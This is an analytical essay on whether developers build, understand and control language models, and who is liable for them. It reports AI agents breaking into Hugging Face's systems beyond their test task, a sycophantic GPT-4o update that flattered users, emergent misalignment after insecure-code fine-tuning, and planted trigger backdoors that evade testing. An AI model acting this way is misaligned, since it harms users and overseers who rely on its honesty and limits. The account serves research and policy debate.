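A model can have builders even though, as those who deny this rightly point out, nobody chose the value of any particular parameter. A baker likewise makes a loaf without deciding where each bubble will go. Trott imagines engineers who make a machine of cogs and levers, adjust it until its exhaust fumes form the right patterns, and then find to their surprise that it can drive. They would not know which levers did the steering, but it would be odd to deny that they had built the machine.

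Others conclude that someone else must have built the models, perhaps a secret group or something not human. They reason that since the supposed makers cannot explain a model, the real maker must be someone who can. Floridi notes that when people can only observe a thing and no human maker is apparent, those who believe in a purpose behind nature tend to look for its ultimate blueprint.

This is an inference from ignorance. The ignorance would support a hidden author only if it were more likely with one than without one, but we would already expect it from ordinary training. Researchers have trained networks with a handful of neurons and still found thousands of competing explanations for them. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other and even to themselves.

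There is also direct evidence against a hidden author, from models whose developers publish everything. For the Pythia models, the research group EleutherAI released the data, the code and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training, along with tools for recovering the exact order in which the model saw the text. The Allen Institute for AI has done much the same for OLMo. With simple gradient descent, the final value of any parameter is

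final value = starting value − step size × (slope₁ + slope₂ + … + slope_T)

with one slope for each of the T steps of training. The optimisers used for large models calculate the changes in a more complicated way, but the final value is still the starting value plus all the changes. Every number in the model therefore has a complete history, and outsiders can recalculate parts of it. This history explains how the number came to be what it is, but not what the number does in the model.

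A hidden author could only have acted through the code, the data, the starting values or the hardware. Outsiders can read the code and search the data, then repeat the training with new starting values on their own machines. Each run produces different parameters but similar abilities. In 2024, Karpathy needed only $672 and 24 hours to train a model about as large and capable as the largest GPT-2. He had to use different text because OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data.

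No experiment could refute the claim that a hidden author secretly intervenes in every run to produce exactly the result of the published calculation, but the claim explains nothing that the calculation does not. For a closed model, outsiders cannot rule out that somebody tampered with the data or the code, but they would need evidence to conclude that somebody did, and the difficulty of understanding the model is not evidence of tampering.

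### Evidence about whose model it is

A company can hide who built a model by copying another company's model and releasing it under its own name. Asking the model who made it provides only weak evidence. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but by then the web was also full of text in which chatbots say that OpenAI made them, and a model trained on such text might repeat the claim. Developers can also train a model to give any name they like, so a copied model may well name the company that copied it as its maker.

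Rare shared mistakes are better evidence. In 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Chinese researchers noticed that it could read characters from bamboo strips about 2,300 years old. They had scanned and labelled these characters to train their own model, and had not published the data. Llama3-V also made the same errors as their model. Members of the team apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

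If the parameters of two models are public, researchers can compare them directly. When the models were trained separately, the fifth neuron in a layer of one has no special connection to the fifth neuron in the same layer of the other, but if one model began as a copy of the other, the two neurons will usually still match after further training. In 2025 Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford turned this into a statistical test. They measured how well the neurons of two models matched in their original order, then shuffled one model's neurons many times and measured again. If the original order matches much better than the shuffled ones, the models are almost certainly related. They also devised a test for cases where someone has reordered the neurons to hide the copying.

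A dispute in July 2025 involved weaker evidence. On 30 June, the Chinese company Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A developer could do this by copying the smaller model's MLP blocks several times to make the experts of a larger one, then training the result further. According to Zhang (2025), the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters. The paper also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

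Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its AI lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports. But the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The paper soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

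HonestAGI measured how widely the attention parameters were spread in each layer, then compared how that spread changed from layer to layer, rather than comparing the parameters one by one. The correlation is less conclusive than it sounds, because two models can correlate strongly on this measure without having any parameters in common. If the spread in four layers is 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one model and 2, 3, 5 and 6 in another, the correlation is 0.96 just because both rise with depth. Defenders of Pangu replied that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models from different companies.

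The copyright notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, as Huawei admitted, but the code that runs a model is separate from its parameters. Alibaba's licence required anyone who reused the code to keep such notices. Soon afterwards, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu accused the lab of copying other companies' models. The accusation is worth investigating but hard to check. Huawei could have provided much better evidence by giving independent experts its training logs and a series of early checkpoints. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters and a very high loss, while one that began as a copy of Qwen would predict text fairly well from the start.

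Comparing parameters does not help detect distillation, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers without sharing any of its parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. That month OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, in a memo to a US House committee.

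Anthropic said that it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Such records can show who sent the requests, but only the accused companies' training records could show how the answers were used. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their effect. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, which is tiny compared with a pretraining dataset, but DeepSeek had considerably improved other companies' models with 800,000 examples. If all the accusations are true, the companies took some of their training material without permission, but Anthropic still did not build the Chinese models, which have their own architecture, pretraining and parameters.

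### The provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids most of these difficulties by defining a legal role, the provider. For a general-purpose model, this is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or for payment. The definition does not depend on understanding the model, so a company cannot avoid the role by arguing that it does not know how its model works.

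The Act requires providers to describe the architecture, the data, the training method, and the main design choices and the reasons for them, all of which belong to the specification. They must also describe the relevance of the different parameters "as applicable", but no developer could do that for billions of parameters one at a time.

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Typical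 further training uses far fewer, perhaps a billion. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for its modification.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For most models the figure is a third of 10²³ operations, or only about 80 billion tokens in this example. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

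The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The amendments to the Act it proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and did not change the definition of a provider.

The computing test and an inquiry into a model's origin can give different results. Huawei reported training Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens, with 16 billion parameters active for each token. Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models. On those figures, training Pangu Pro MoE took roughly 80% as much computing as training Qwen2.5-14B. If Huawei had done all of that training on a copy of Qwen2.5-14B and sold the result in the EU, it would still have counted as the provider.

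## Who controls a model, and who answers for it

Under the AI Act, a company can be the provider of a model whether or not it controls the model. Many people doubt that any company does. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the people building the most advanced models "admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". The word "fully" matters because developers plainly control some things about their models. How much their ignorance limits them depends on what they are trying to control.

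### Four kinds of control

Someone might control whether a model runs, its training, its general tendencies (such as how often it refuses requests), or a particular representation inside it.

Controlling whether a model runs takes almost no understanding of it. Anyone who has the parameters and a computer to run them on can do it. OpenAI can withdraw a version of ChatGPT, but Meta cannot switch off a copy of Llama 3 on someone else's machine. Whoever runs a model also decides what it can reach, such as the internet or a company's files. But being able to stop a model helps only if somebody notices in time that it should be stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a set of test problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

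Developers also control training without understanding the network it produces, as Meta's engineers did when they rescued the training of OPT-175B.

Developers can control a model's general tendencies without knowing how it works internally, but only if somebody measures them. They train the model, test how often it refuses requests or makes things up, and then adjust the training.

The argument that designers can't control what they don't understand is strongest for particular representations. To change what a model represents about one subject without changing anything else, researchers first have to find its representation of that subject.

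Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, rejects the general argument. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. In VentureBeat's summary of his view, people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions, not by whether they are fully transparent. Kapoor points out that developers can filter a model's answers without looking inside the model. He also distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on how people connect the model to the world.

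This is a good reply for the first three kinds of control, but other technologies are less opaque than the comparison suggests. Airline passengers don't need to understand metal fatigue, but aircraft engineers do, and that is how they know where to look for cracks. Developers of language models often have to guess where to look. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, yet a service with ten million conversations a day would produce a thousand cases in that time. Barez and colleagues add that tests of behaviour can't be relied on to catch a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals.

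### Changing a model on purpose

Researchers do have some control over particular representations. In steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction, v, to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α suppresses the feature. Anthropic did something similar with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in May 2024 it let the public use the altered model for a day. When someone asked the model how to spend $10, its answer was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. The researchers got the subject they had chosen, but it also appeared in answers where it did not belong.

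Overlap between features can cause other side effects. Adding αv changes the reading of another feature with direction w by α(v · w), where v · w is the overlap between the two directions. In the layer that stores three features in two dimensions, every overlap is −0.5, so adding two units of the first feature lowers the readings of the other two by 1, which is enough to erase the second feature if it was active at a strength of 1.

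Something like this may happen in large models. In October 2024 Anthropic published tests of 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering could change the bias in a model's answers without much loss of ability. But turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" also increased the model's age bias, which would have been hard to guess from the label.

People can often change a model's behaviour without knowing anything about its representations. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two open models bring a chosen concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, further training came second, and steering with autoencoder features did much worse. This supports Kapoor's view, at least when the person giving the instruction can check the answer.

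Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability during training. It argues that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the recipe and try again, without being able to steer the model during training. Goodfire wants to see what each example would teach a model and choose what the model learns from it.

Suppose a developer trains a model on texts that solve mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. The model will get better at mathematics, but it will also start talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the slope of the loss with respect to the residual stream at each token, g, and calculates a score for every autoencoder feature:

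score = average over tokens of a × (v · g)

Here a is the feature's activation and v is its direction. The scores estimate how strongly the text affects each feature. In Goodfire's example, the text affected features for mathematics and for pirate speech, but also one for encouraging language.

Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails because the model learns pirate speech another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem. It also describes training a model with rewards from a probe that detects hallucinations (statements a model has made up). The model could learn to evade the probe instead of making up fewer things. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, and reports that hallucinations fell and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

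Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, and it acknowledges that its techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours. Its essay also concedes to the sceptics that developers can design a model intentionally only to the extent that they can interpret it.

### When training changes more than intended

Even developers with complete control over training can produce a model with a tendency they did not want. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release, and took about a day to complete the withdrawal.

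OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked useful separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version had done well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

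OpenAI controlled the training and could stop running the model, but it lost control of the model's tendency to flatter, which it was not measuring. Preventing this did not require understanding the model's neurons. Researchers had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer flattering answers to correct ones, so a designer could have predicted that rewarding approval might produce flattery and tested for it.

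A second case was much harder to predict. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight open questions they had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions they had chosen before the test, the figure was about 6%.

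In another version of the data, the user explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become misaligned, even though the assistant's replies were the same. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment, which apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

In June 2025 Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found part of the mechanism. They compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features before and after training of this kind, and several features that seemed to correspond to personas had become more active. The most important one normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Further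 training on about 120 examples of secure code removed the misbehaviour.

These interventions are good evidence that the feature contributes to the misbehaviour, but they do not explain why training strengthened a general persona instead of teaching only a narrow habit of writing bad code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues suggested a reason in July 2025. In their experiments, a general change towards harmful behaviour lowered the loss more than a narrow change of the same size, so gradient descent tended to find the general one.

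Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that developers cannot control the result just by choosing the data. Developers' lack of understanding was most harmful before anyone knew what to test for. They are not helpless, though, because once researchers knew about the problem, they could detect it, partly explain it and reverse it. Training on 120 examples of secure code reversed it, and researchers could have done this without knowing about the persona feature.

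### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has argued in court that a developer has too much control over its model. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Claude a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. It won in California in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it two to one in September.

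The Pentagon at first assumed that Anthropic could control whether the model runs. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) found no support for this. Once Anthropic has supplied the model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Pentagon's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. The Pentagon later said that real-time access was not its true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

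The appeals court based its ruling on control over training and over the model's tendencies, both of which a poisoned version would require. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says that Anthropic admits encoding restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that training shapes every new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply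 chain risk*, 2026).

The court thus accepted that a company can influence a model enough to create a security risk even if it cannot explain how the model works. But the judges also worried about this lack of understanding. At the hearing in May, they asked whether Claude's "black box" nature justified the designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

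These worries are compatible, because a developer can train a model to refuse a certain kind of request more often without being able to guarantee what it will do with each one. A buyer therefore faces both deliberate restrictions and accidental failures. But accidental failures are no reason to single out Anthropic. In California the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

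It is also unclear how far the disputed restrictions depended on control of the model. The California court found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic could try to train the restrictions into a later version, but that version would have to distinguish surveillance of Americans from permitted intelligence work using only the prompt. It would probably make mistakes, and the Pentagon could notice them.

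The Pentagon can check for some kinds of manipulation. Before approving each new version, the Pentagon and its cloud providers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with expected results. Broad refusals are easy to find this way. If a new version refused 5% of requests of a certain kind, a test of 100 such requests would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

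Deliberately hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave misaligned answers when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and almost never otherwise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token phrases, so a buyer could not try them all. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a back door that nobody could feasibly discover by testing the model's outputs. They also showed that access to the parameters would not help for certain simple kinds of network, but they did not show this for trained language models.

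Having a language model's parameters may help a buyer detect hidden misbehaviour. In 2024 Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, but simple probes on the activations could usually detect when a model was about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour, and a hostile developer could try to hide it from probes.

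A buyer can therefore check for open restrictions but cannot rule out hidden sabotage by any developer. The California judge observed that many suppliers of defence software could add unwanted functions in an update without being detected. The Pentagon could keep an older version it had already tested, but, as the appeals court pointed out, it would then miss improvements.

The courts reached different results largely because the two laws define risk differently. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the appeals case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The appeals court majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. *D.C. Circuit's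 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling treats openly stated contract terms like hostile acts. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

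The majority's definition could fit any major developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

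### The responsibility gap

The Pentagon wanted to hold a developer accountable for influence the developer might use. More often, people want to hold developers accountable for harm nobody intended, and in those cases the developer's ignorance looks like a possible excuse.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument of this kind in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions. But a machine that learns acts on rules that its maker did not write and cannot predict, so it would be unfair to blame the maker for what it does. The user has no more control than the maker. Society must therefore either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible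 for some of the harm they do.

Part of his argument concerns machines that keep learning after they leave the maker. Most language models do not, so a developer can test the exact version it will release. The developer still cannot predict every answer, because users will write prompts it has not tried.

A more general objection is that Matthias should look at the developer's control over how a model is built and released, rather than over its individual outputs. OpenAI chose the rewards, the tests and the release date, even though it did not choose any particular flattering answer. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict when it will attack, but chooses to keep it knowing that tigers are unpredictable. English and American law have long held keepers of dangerous wild animals liable for injuries, even if they were careful.

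The tiger example also shows the difference between blame and liability. If engineers took every reasonable precaution against a failure that nobody had imagined, it may be wrong to blame them. Their company can still pay compensation, since it profited from the model and was better placed than the victim to reduce the risk. Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for some harms, but the victims don't necessarily have to bear the cost.

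In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford argue that talk of mystery can help developers avoid responsibility. They describe how people present deep learning as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to find deep truths about people's identities, emotions and characters. A company can sell a system by promising accuracy, then cite the mystery to explain why nobody is answerable for the system's decisions.

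This is a criticism of how people talk about ignorance, and the ignorance can still be real. When Amodei wrote that people do not understand their own AI creations, he was calling for more research and asking governments to encourage it, which is hardly a way of avoiding scrutiny. It helps to ask which kind of knowledge a developer says it lacks. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named a reward signal and a missing test, so anyone could ask why the test was missing, which would not have been possible if OpenAI had said only that the model had developed a mind of its own.

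### What the law asks a developer to foresee

Courts have long awarded compensation without knowing exactly what went wrong inside a product. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Gladys Escola, a waitress injured by a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in her hand. She could not say what was wrong with the bottle, but the court allowed the jury to infer that the company had been careless, because bottles do not normally explode if the bottler takes proper care.

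The California law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest version of Matthias's argument in court. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, so the law does not make developers liable for everything their models do.

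The European Union's new product liability directive does more to help claimants. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after release.

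An ordinary person could find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm, and the court must then presume it. The maker can try to rebut the presumption, but a developer that cannot explain its own model may find this difficult, which can make it more likely to be held liable.

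A maker can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer cannot rely on having failed to look, or on the fact that nobody could explain the mechanism. If ordinary tests would have revealed that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, the defence fails even if nobody could have traced the advice through the network.

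California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month. If AB 316 applies, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect such an attack.

In negligence law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected harm of that general kind, even if nobody could have predicted exactly when or how it would happen. Developers can often foresee the general kind of harm from average performance alone. If one agent in 10,000 goes beyond its instructions in testing, a developer that starts a million agents should expect about a hundred to do so, even though it cannot say which ones or why.

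What counts as foreseeable also changes as researchers publish their findings. Someone who trained a model on insecure code in 2024 could fairly say that nobody expected it to start praising Nazis, but anyone who does so now has had ample warning. The suit against OpenAI is therefore likely to depend more on the company's test results from before July 2026, and what it did about them, than on whether anyone can explain what happened inside the agents' networks.
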